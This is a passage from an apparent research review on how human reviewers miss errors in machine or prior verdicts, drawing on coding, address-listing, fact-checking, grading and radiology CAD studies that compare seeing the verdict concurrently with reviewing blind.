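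In Harris and French's samples, which averaged about 920 codes, wrong majorities hid about five errors per coder. The system also charged all three coders with an error when they all entered different codes, even though the blind expert accepted at least one of the codes in 90 percent of such cases. This added about three undeserved errors per coder, which partly offset the hidden ones. The rest of the shortfall came from cases where the expert agreed with none of the three coders.

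Shared mistakes also explain the lowest figure in the table, 3.05 percent. It is an estimate of the error rate an office would find if an expert reviewed only the codes on which two coders disagreed. The expert would not see the 25,897 of 27,952 codes on which the original clerk and the sample coder agreed. In the study, the expert coded every certificate and put the clerks' error rate at 4.11 percent. About a quarter of the errors she counted were therefore in codes on which the two coders had agreed.

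The 3.05 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much seeing the earlier codes swayed the experts. The error rate they found across all the certificates is a better measure. After the researchers removed the experts' own mistakes, that rate was 3.60 percent with the codes in view and 4.27 percent without them, so the experts found about a sixth fewer errors when they could see the codes. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap, because the same six people did both jobs, each taking five lots with the codes in view and five others without them.

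They also appeared to make fewer mistakes of their own, on 0.56 percent of codes compared with 1.26 percent when working blind, and all six improved. The scoring helped them here, because it relied on agreement with four other coders and they had seen the work of two of them.

Seeing the earlier work could have led experts to find fewer errors by reminding them of acceptable alternatives. Harris and French found little sign of this in the overall numbers. Experts listed alternative codes for 394 certificates when they could see earlier work and for 404 when they could not. But the alternatives they listed were different. When only the expert with access listed alternatives for a certificate, she accepted both coders' versions in 63 percent of the places where the coders differed. When only the blind expert listed them, the figure was 27 percent. Seeing a code seems to have made even an expert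 more likely to find it acceptable, but these data can't show how often she was right to.

### Planted errors in lists of addresses

Researchers in the coding studies all had to work out afterwards which codes were wrong. Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, avoided much of this difficulty by planting the errors. Survey organisations that interview people at home need a list of the homes in each area. In dependent listing, a worker takes an existing list into the field, deletes homes that don't exist and adds any that are missing. In one respect, this is more like reviewing machine verdicts than the coding studies were, because the list may come from an address database and doesn't name a colleague as its author.

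Eckman removed 556 real homes, about 6 percent of the total, from the lists for 49 areas across the United States and added 421 invented ones. Eleven experienced listers then updated the altered lists. For comparison, other listers had covered the same areas without a starting list. The table shows the share of each kind of home that ended up on the finished lists in the 46 areas where Eckman could match all the addresses.

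| | Started from the altered list | Started with no list |
|---|---|---|
| Real homes left on the list | 96.1% | 86.7% |
| Real homes removed from the list | 64.7% | 81.7% |
| Invented homes added to the list | 25.1% | 6.6% |

The existing list clearly helped where it was right, because the people who had it recorded more of the real homes. Where it was wrong, they did worse than people with no list at all. The removed homes were somewhat harder to find in any case, since listers without a list also recorded fewer of them. After allowing for that, Eckman estimated that taking a home off the list lowered its chance of appearing on the finished one by 26.5 percentage points. The invented homes gained 18.5 points from being on it. (A few of them seem to have been real by coincidence, and errors in matching addresses may account for others.)

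The listers who updated the list deleted three-quarters of the invented homes but restored fewer than two-thirds of the missing ones. A false entry gives the checker a particular address to look for, but nothing prompts the checker to look for a missing home. An omission from the list corresponds to a detection program's failure to flag something.

Both effects were larger in buildings with several homes. Some listers told Eckman that when a building was locked and they couldn't count the flats, they could only trust the list. An anonymous worker on the address check for the 2010 US census said supervisors told workers to accept the list if they couldn't get into a building after two visits. The worker also described a building that a colleague did enter, where more than 200 people could have been living in illegally divided single rooms but the list had fewer than 10 homes.

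Contrary to Eckman's expectation, listers did not become more suspicious when a list contained many mistakes. They were less likely to restore a missing home in areas where she had altered about 11 or 12 percent of the list than in areas where she had altered about 6 percent. For houses, the difference was 13 percentage points. For invented homes, the difference was too small to be reliable. Anyone designing an audit would need better evidence than this to assume that reviewers will notice when a machine gets worse and check its verdicts more carefully. However, Eckman suggested that even her worst lists may have been accurate enough to keep the listers' trust.

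## Why do people miss machine errors when the verdict is visible?

A reviewer can click "confirm" on a wrong verdict for several reasons. The verdict may have influenced how she read the case, or she may have stopped reading once she saw it. She may have noticed the error but not wanted to type a correction. Or she may have disagreed with the machine, remembered that it is rarely wrong, and decided that the mistake was probably hers. The log shows the same click in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a shorter correction form would help a reviewer who dislikes typing, but not one who has stopped reading.

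### Yielding to a better judge

Suppose a machine is right on 98 percent of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right on 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The machine is right and the reviewer wrong in 9.8 percent of cases (0.98 × 0.10), and the reviewer is right and the machine wrong in 1.8 percent (0.02 × 0.90). They disagree on 11.6 percent of cases, and the machine is right in about 84 percent of those. A reviewer who wants the best final answer and knows nothing else about the case should therefore accept the machine's verdict every time. The final labels will be 98 percent correct, but the audit will find none of the machine's errors.

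Real reviewers usually also know which cases they find clear. Suppose this reviewer is 99.5 percent accurate on the half of the cases she finds clear and 80.5 percent accurate on the rest, which still averages 90 percent. She is then more accurate than the machine on the clear cases, so she should overrule it on those and defer to it on the rest.

| What the reviewer does | Final labels correct | Machine errors caught | Error rate reported (true rate 2%) |
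|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own judgment | 90% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Always yields to the machine | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Overrules it only on clear cases | 98.8% | 50% | 1.2% |

A reviewer following the third policy makes the best decisions but misses half of the machine's errors. Telling her to resist the machine would help her catch more of its errors but make her final labels worse. The first policy suits an audit better, although most of the errors she reports under it are her own, and someone would have to adjudicate them.

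If the reviewer and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, the reviewer has more reason to defer to the machine when they disagree. At the extreme, the reviewer gets wrong every case that the machine gets wrong. They then disagree on only 8 percent of cases, and the machine is right in all of them.

Reviewers can also defer to the AI on cases that people judge better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of them, and the majority vote of each sentence's raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent and the majority vote on 71.3 percent. Raters who always deferred to the AI because it was better on average would have missed errors they could have caught.

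### Anchoring on a suggestion

If people follow a suggestion simply because they can see it, they should follow it about as closely whether or not they are told that a machine produced it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in their experiment on community conversations. One group of annotators saw GPT-4's labels under "Suggested tags", a second saw them under "Suggested tags from AI", and a third saw the same labels already highlighted on the form.

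When annotators worked without suggestions, 40 percent of GPT-4's labels were also applied by a majority of the five people reading each excerpt. With suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent in all three groups. Telling annotators that the labels came from an AI made little difference, so trust in machines can't explain much of the rise, though some people in the first group, who weren't told the source, may have guessed it.

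These annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people working alone, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They failed about as many basic comprehension questions as people working alone, and felt more confident in their answers. They seem to have read the excerpts, but with an answer already in mind, which fits anchoring better than laziness.

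People's labels also moved toward the suggestions of a different model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's suggestions with those of Llama 3.1, Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 against the labels of unassisted people to 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4 had also reached 0.79 against the labels it had influenced, even though the two models often disagreed and Llama scored only 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

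Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people follow the same wrong answer more closely when they think it came from a machine. Their preregistered experiment involved 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the proper mark was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an algorithm had.

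| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the proper one | Mark credited to a colleague | Mark credited to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Original mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues found that when a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an algorithm had set it stayed further from the proper mark. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22 percent, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, and 0.2 points, or about 14 percent, in the raw averages. The study found no reliable difference between the two sources for marks that were too lenient.

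The algorithm's name had a small effect compared with the error that remained in all four groups. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so the teachers removed roughly half of a harsh error and a little over a third of a lenient one. Anchoring may explain some of the remaining error. But every teacher saw a wrong mark, and some might have given the weak exercise more than 2 points even without seeing one. The experiment had no group that graded from a blank form, so it can't show how much a blind review would have helped.

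Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference for harsh marks to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. This part of their argument is weaker because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and because they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks.

### Searching less

Anchoring can distort a careful reading, but people who see a verdict may also decide they needn't read so carefully. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured this with a fact-checking experiment in which participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants had a link to a Google search, could use other sources, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

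For some statements, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. For others, they saw only that 65 percent of the statements in the whole collection were true. Every participant worked under both of these conditions and others, in random order.

| | GPT-4o's estimate shown | Estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Statements judged correctly | 72.3% | 68.9% |
| Participant reported using an outside source | 63.0% | 69.4% |
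| Participant clicked the search link | 37.2% | 41.8% |
| Time per statement | 44.6 seconds | 48.3 seconds |

People searched less when they saw the estimate, especially when GPT-4o was confident. When the estimated probability of truth was above 75 percent, showing it made participants 10.6 percentage points less likely to use an outside source and 7 seconds faster. Between 25 and 75 percent, the changes were 2.9 points and 1 second. Reviewers therefore check less than usual when the model is confident, including when its verdict is wrong.

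Searching less did only modest harm, however. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the quality of people's own information, excluding what they had learned from GPT-4o, and found it only slightly worse when GPT-4o's estimate was visible. Most of the decline came from statements that GPT-4o had rated as probably false. In this experiment, reduced searching can account for only a small part of any errors people missed.

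Accuracy rose by 3.4 points when people saw GPT-4o's estimate, but that doesn't show whether they caught more of its mistakes. GPT-4o alone was right on about 73 percent of statements, so people could judge statements more accurately overall by disputing fewer of its correct answers, even if they became worse auditors and caught fewer of its errors. To illustrate with invented rates, the published averages would fit people who caught 55 percent of its errors when working alone and 29 percent with its estimate in view, as long as they also went from disputing 26 percent of its correct answers to disputing 12 percent.

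A machine can save people some of the searching without giving them a verdict. Jain and colleagues tried ten versions of an assistant that researched each sentence on the web. The AI's reasoning was most likely to mislead on the sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, raters relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its label, explanation and confidence, but displaying only search results and quoted evidence helped them where the AI was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate.

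*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar split among people who checked AI answers against a PDF. Some had only the document, some also saw passages retrieved from it, and some saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster without lowering their overall accuracy. But those who read the explanations relied more on the AI and missed errors when the explanation recommended the wrong decision. Those who saw passages relied on the AI less than people with the document alone, and tended to reject answers they should have accepted. The paper speculates that they preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to confirm it.

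### The cost of objecting

Some reviewers may see the error and still let it pass because objecting takes more work. The old coding offices suspected their verifiers of this but never tested it by varying how much work an objection took. Beck and colleagues did, in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited through the online panel Prolific.

Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The screen showed a figure for a certain year and category of emissions "according to the AI", and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, which let them choose the errors. They modeled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with such reports, including garbled digits, figures from the wrong row or column, and figures that did not fit the definitions on the screen.

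They varied three features of the task and assigned participants at random to the eight possible combinations:

- Participants who marked a figure as incorrect either had to enter the right one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75, which went to the most accurate tenth.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, and Beck and colleagues scored only those seven.

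Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions but disputed fewer of the correct ones. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. More than half of the seven suggestions were wrong, so the raw percentages imply that the false-charge rate fell by more than the miss rate rose.

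The requirement therefore did no measurable harm to the accuracy of the final figures. In an audit, however, it would lower the reported error rate in two ways, because reviewers miss more errors and dispute fewer correct suggestions. The same machine would look more accurate simply because the form required more typing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags.

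The researchers call the effect a weak tendency, but ten tables may be too few to show how it grows with fatigue. A reviewer who has already typed 200 corrections may be more reluctant to make another.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but many participants probably lacked knowledge rather than motivation. They caught 82 percent of the garbled digits and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand definitions, such as the difference between two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity.

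Everyone in the experiment saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people would have caught without one. Some people who accepted a figure that broke the definitions might have misunderstood the task and would have picked the same figure from the table unprompted, so hiding the AI's figure would not have helped them. Others might have read the definitions properly if they had no suggestion to rely on, and so would have caught the error in a blind review.

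### Early trust and rare errors

Beck and colleagues designed the first three tables to test whether accurate early suggestions lead people to trust the machine too much later. They found that it made no difference whether the early suggestions were all right or all wrong. The journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, reports the same result.

An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), cited in the same paper, suggests the opposite: people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The two results may be compatible. Three tables give participants little experience with a system, and wrong suggestions at the start could reduce their trust only if they noticed them. An auditor who has watched a model grade correctly for months has much more reason to trust it, and a ten-table experiment can't reproduce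 that.

Reviewers could miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they never became complacent. Take again the reviewer who is right on 90 percent of cases. If the machine is right on 80 percent, she is right in about 69 percent of their disagreements and should overrule it. If the machine improves to 98 percent, she is right in only 16 percent and should defer to it. With the same skill and effort, she goes from catching most of the machine's errors to catching none.

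Reviewers might also pay less attention when errors are rare. If a machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer sees about 49 correct verdicts for each wrong one. The experiments described here provide little evidence on this because their errors were so common. Beck's participants met wrong suggestions in four or seven of their ten tables, every teacher in the Greek study saw a wrong mark, and GPT-4o was wrong on more than a quarter of the Wikipedia statements. Eckman's address lists were closer to ordinary conditions, and her results gave no sign that rarer errors reduce attention, but even her better lists had about 6 percent of entries altered.

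A miss rate measured in one of these experiments may therefore be too low for a very accurate machine. Reviewers would miss more of its errors, both because it is sensible to defer to such a machine and because of any loss of attention.

### Distrust and overcorrection

Some people instead object too much to automated verdicts. Psychologists use the term **algorithm aversion** for a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. In the paper that made the term familiar, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human forecasters.

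Distrust of AI may help auditors catch its errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck's participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong suggestions, disputed more of the correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that helped them.

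The sceptics' higher accuracy is also partly due to the number of errors in the task. Suppose a sceptic misses 30 percent of wrong suggestions and disputes 20 percent of correct ones, while an enthusiast misses 45 percent and disputes 10 percent. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic is right on 74 percent and the enthusiast on 70 percent. If only 2 percent of suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right on about 80 percent and the enthusiast on 89 percent. An office that wants good final labels from an accurate machine might therefore prefer the enthusiast, but an auditor who can send disputes to an adjudicator would still want the sceptic, who catches more errors while raising more disputes to settle.

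Agarwal and colleagues found too little deference even as people searched less. When GPT-4o was confident, participants would have done better to copy its answer than to use their own judgment. The cause was mostly overconfidence in themselves. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. By the researchers' estimate, curing that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and curing the neglect of GPT-4o's estimate by only 0.1. (Professional radiologists in an earlier study erred in the opposite way, judging their own ability well and giving the AI too little weight.)

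Overconfidence of this kind helps an audit catch machine errors, because people who think too highly of their own judgment overrule the machine more often, including when it is wrong. But they also overrule correct verdicts, which does more harm as machines improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best combination of person and machine would be only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone. A participant who kept overruling the newer model would mostly add errors.

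People who say they distrust algorithms may defer to them anyway. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade and had ethical doubts about it, yet they let the algorithm's harsh marks stand more than a colleague's. An office can't rely on its reviewers' stated scepticism to prevent this deference in an audit.

### When a visible answer did no measurable harm

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), seeing a model's suggestions did not make people noticeably worse at the questions the model got wrong. The researchers chose 191 questions that GPT-5-mini answered with little confidence, covering general knowledge, long documents and deception detection. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

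On the test portion of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 percent without help to 38.3 percent with it. They gained 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

Two things may explain why people's accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong. People shown two answers have to choose between them, and the second may be right when the first is wrong. People also did so badly on these questions without help that they had few correct answers to give up. A reviewer who would have caught 80 percent of errors unaided could lose far more from seeing a single verdict. The help also did not make participants good auditors. Xu and colleagues found that they improved mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions and seldom by overriding its errors.

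The same paper gives a rough idea of how many errors people miss without seeing a verdict. Across the wider set of questions, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31 percent, and people working alone answered fewer than a third of those correctly. Some of their wrong answers would have shown up as mismatches in a blind review, though an adjudicator would have found both the person and the model wrong. The audit would have recorded agreement where people made the same mistake as the model.

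## What has radiology found by comparing concurrent and second reading?

Since at least 2010, radiologists have been comparing concurrent review with sequential review, which they call second reading, on the same scans. Most of their experiments involve **computer-aided detection** (CAD), in which a program marks possible abnormalities on a scan and a radiologist decides whether they are real.

The chatbot company's model gives one verdict on each answer, whereas a detection program may place several marks on a scan or none, and leaving an area unmarked amounts to a verdict that there is nothing to report there. A radiologist can inspect a mark on healthy tissue and dismiss it, but can find an unmarked tumour only by searching the rest of the scan, much as Eckman's listers had to look for homes missing from their lists.

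Older programs found most tumours but also made many false marks. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which R2 ImageChecker, a program for breast X-rays, marked about 90 percent of cancers but placed an average of two marks per case. A radiologist using such a program spends much of the time dismissing marks.

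The two designs differ in when the radiologist searches for abnormalities the program has not marked. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, describe concurrent reading of lung scans, in which the radiologist accepts or rejects each mark, then looks for unmarked nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers). In second reading, the radiologist searches the image before seeing any marks. The radiologist should then keep every finding from that search, marked or not, so the marks can only add to the list. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that the FDA requires American radiologists to view the image without the program's marks before viewing it with them.

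### Colon and lung scans

The most careful comparison of the two designs used CT colonography, a scan that radiologists check for colon polyps. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, combined two studies that shared 102 patients, 56 with polyps and 46 without. Sixteen experienced radiologists read every case alone, with concurrent CAD and with CAD as second reader, in random order and at least a month apart. Ten radiologists who had never read CT colonography scans read the cases alone and then, two months later, with concurrent CAD.

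In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with polyps whom the radiologists identified, and specificity is the share of patients without polyps whom they cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Polyps of 6 mm or more found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, alone | 57.5% | 91.0% | 51.0% |
| Experienced, concurrent reading | 62.1% | 88.3% | 54.0% |
| Experienced, second reading | 64.4% | 89.0% | 60.1% |
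| Inexperienced, alone | 39.1% | 94.1% | 28.5% |
| Inexperienced, concurrent reading | 53.2% | 88.0% | 38.5% |

Second reading did slightly better than concurrent reading on all three measures. It raised the experienced readers' sensitivity by 6.9 points (95% CI 2.8 to 11.2). Concurrent reading raised it by 4.6 points (95% CI −0.2 to 9.3), which could be due to chance. The two gains differ by only 2.3 points and their intervals mostly overlap, so this is weak evidence that second reading is better.

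Boone and colleagues also combined gains and losses in one score. In an earlier survey, patients and health professionals judged, on average, that one extra correct detection was worth six extra false alarms. If a quarter of the people screened have polyps, there are three people without polyps for every person with them, so a point of specificity counts for half a point of sensitivity (3/6). Second reading scored 6.0 and concurrent reading 3.2. Hospitals need this kind of score to choose a workflow, but they can learn little from it about how often radiologists catch the program's mistakes.

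The newest review on lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), covers older programs. It found seven usable studies, published between 2010 and 2022. Only one of them, by Hsu and colleagues (2021), reported sensitivity for both designs. The six readers in that study found 64 percent of nodules when reading alone, 80 percent in concurrent reading and 82 percent in second reading.

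Across the seven studies, second reading raised sensitivity by 12 to 18 percentage points and concurrent reading by 8 to 16. The studies used different radiologists, scans and programs, and unaided sensitivity ranged from 21 to 74 percent. The review lists one study (Murchison and colleagues, 2022) under concurrent reading in its results but under second reading in its description of the programs. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found more of them when radiologists used the program, but Singh and colleagues could not separate these results by reading design.

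Second reading should take longer, since the radiologist goes back over the scan. Singh and colleagues pooled three studies of second reading and estimated that it took 78 seconds more per case than unaided reading. From two studies of concurrent reading, they estimated that it took 11 seconds less than unaided reading. Neither estimate is reliable, and the interval for concurrent reading runs from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower. Gleeson and colleagues also call the evidence limited, though they mention several studies in which concurrent reading was quicker than second reading and only minimally less accurate.

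Nair and colleagues timed radiologists in a working screening programme, but the marks came from trained radiographers (the staff who operate the scanners) instead of software. Four radiologists took an average of 7.2 minutes per scan with the marks and 9.1 without them, and the marks raised their sensitivity from 77.5 to 90.8 percent. Some of that rise may reflect how the study defined a true nodule, since radiographers' marks could contribute nodules to the reference standard. The standard was limited to nodules that the radiologists had agreed on or an arbiter had confirmed, so a nodule that everyone overlooked did not count as a miss.

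### What average sensitivity leaves out

All of these figures average over tumours or polyps that the program marked and ones that it missed. If the program marks a share s of them, then

sensitivity = s × (share of marked ones found) + (1 − s) × (share of unmarked ones found)

Only the last bracket measures how well radiologists catch missing marks, and the better the program is, the less that bracket counts. The following invented figures are for a program that marks 90 percent of tumours:

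| | Marked tumours found | Unmarked tumours found | All tumours found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Second reading | 86% | 56% | 83% |

A trial would show no difference between the two designs, even though radiologists caught almost three times as many of the program's misses in second reading as in concurrent reading. Hsu and colleagues found a two-point difference, which could mask a similar gap in either direction.

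To reveal it, researchers would have to report results separately for the cases the program got right and the cases it got wrong. None of the seven lung studies published each reader's result on each case, which would let others separate the cases this way. Boone and colleagues published their raw data, but their planned outcomes divided polyps by size, not by whether the program had marked them.

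A trial also needs enough program errors to study. In a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without the program's marks, which made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity. The program missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers. Alberdi and colleagues thought this was too few to show what readers do when the program fails, so they assembled a new set of cases.

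### Cancers the program did not mark

The new set contained 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the British trial judged the set with the program's marks and recalled only 52 percent of the cancers for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to judge the cases without marks, to check whether the cases were simply hard.

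| Correct decisions | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with and without the program's marks differed most on the cancers that the program did not mark. Experienced readers thought six of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. When those six are excluded, readers with marks recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers and readers without marks recalled 54 percent.

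Some of the gap may come from differences between the readers, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them to the two groups at random. The group without marks recalled more patients of every kind, including healthy ones and those whose cancers the program had marked correctly. If the 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers reflects a greater general readiness to recall, about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers could be due to the absence of marks on those cancers. The number is smaller if correct marks helped the group that saw them, because the difference in readiness would then be more than 9 points.

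Readers who saw the marks had some reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, between 6 and 11 healthy cases had no marks, but only one or two cancers did. In the new set, 18 healthy cases and 9 cancers had no marks. The researchers had not told readers about the change, and some didn't notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

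Alberdi and colleagues had told these readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. These instructions described second reading, but nobody recorded what the readers thought before they saw the marks, so a reader could skim the films or drop an early suspicion undetected.

An Italian experiment did record radiologists' judgments before they saw a program's marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) used 120 mammograms that had originally been reported as normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer within two years. Nineteen radiologists read the set alone, then read it again one to two weeks later with the program's marks and without seeing their first answers. The program failed to mark 16 of the cancers, so each session included 304 readings of unmarked cancers.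 The radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of those readings when they worked alone and in 31 when they had the program. People do change their minds when they reread a scan, but random changes would go in both directions and would be unlikely to produce this drop.

The study's main result does not show this loss. Ciatto and colleagues reported that the program raised sensitivity from 32.2 to 42.1 percent. But they counted any cancer that a radiologist had suspected in the first session as found in the second, even if the radiologist no longer suspected it. They reasoned that a missing mark should never cancel a recall. Replacing the 77 suspicions carried over with the 31 that radiologists actually reported lowers sensitivity with the program to about 34 percent, barely better than reading alone.

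This way of counting applies to a clinic where radiologists can add findings to their first judgment but cannot withdraw any. A clinic that only advises them not to withdraw findings may get a result closer to the lower figure.

### Wrong ratings and false marks

In some later experiments, the AI rated the whole case, which is closer to the chatbot company's verdicts. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

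| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but they don't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. For a radiologist who would have rated 60 percent of the cases correctly alone, the right suggestions account for about 20 points of the difference and the wrong ones for the rest. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, has a related problem. It counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion, but a trainee might have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

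*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience protects people, especially as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still misjudged most of the cases with a wrong AI rating. It does show that a false mark can mislead people even when they can inspect the spot themselves.

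*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI will catch each other's errors when they work together.

None of these experiments compared how concurrent and second reading handle the program's errors, but Kunar did, using university students in place of radiologists. After some training, 20 students looked for tumours that she had inserted into a tenth of the mammograms. Marks appeared either with the image or after the student's first answer, which the student could then change. In each condition, 60 of the 100 tumours had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had none.

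The students missed fewer tumours when they answered before seeing the marks, particularly when the mark was in the wrong place, and they raised no more false alarms. This benefit depended on the marks appearing every time. In another experiment, where students could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer, they viewed them for only 34 percent of the images. They missed 32 percent of tumours, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared with the image, although they raised fewer false alarms.

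Kunar's result supports second reading, but the students who answered first also saw every image twice. They may have found some tumours simply because they looked again.

### Readers, memory and the order of reading

Radiologists vary so much that comparing one group with another can mislead. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, within the group that saw the computer's marks, the weakest reader recalled 27 percent of the cancers and the strongest recalled 70 percent. Most trials therefore use a crossed design, in which every radiologist reads every case under every condition, so each radiologist's results can be compared across conditions.

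The analysis must allow for chance in the choice of both radiologists and patients, since others might have given a different result. Boone and colleagues randomly resampled both groups 2,000 times and took their confidence intervals from the spread of the results. Singh and colleagues lacked the data to account for repeated readings by the same radiologists, and warn that their intervals are probably too narrow.

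A radiologist who reads the same case twice may remember it. To make this less likely, researchers leave a gap between the readings, called a washout period. Ciatto and colleagues left one to two weeks, and Boone and colleagues left at least a month. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks.

A washout period helps readers forget the scans, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice. The ten inexperienced radiologists in Boone and colleagues' study always did their reading with the program second, after working through about a hundred scans of a type that was new to them. Some of their 14-point gain in sensitivity may have come from that practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also put the AI reading last. Ciatto and colleagues defended the same order, saying that the unaided reading had to come first because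 they wanted to know how the program changes it. They doubted that remembering an image would make anyone more accurate.

Researchers can avoid a fixed order by using independent reads, in which the unaided reading has its own session. Boone and colleagues did this with the experienced radiologists and randomised which session came first. In a sequential read, the first half of a second reading also serves as the unaided reading. This saves a session and removes some noise, since readers' judgements of the same case often change from one session to the next. In the British mammogram trial, readers who saw the same case with and without marks made different recall decisions about 28 percent of the time.

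In a sequential read, the aided judgment always benefits from an extra look, and radiologists may undercall, or report too few findings, in the unaided one, as the FDA warns. The FDA's remedy is to withhold the program's output on some cases, which gives radiologists a reason to treat every first reading as if it were the last. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected to see a program's marks afterward looked at less of the image in their first search than people who had no program.

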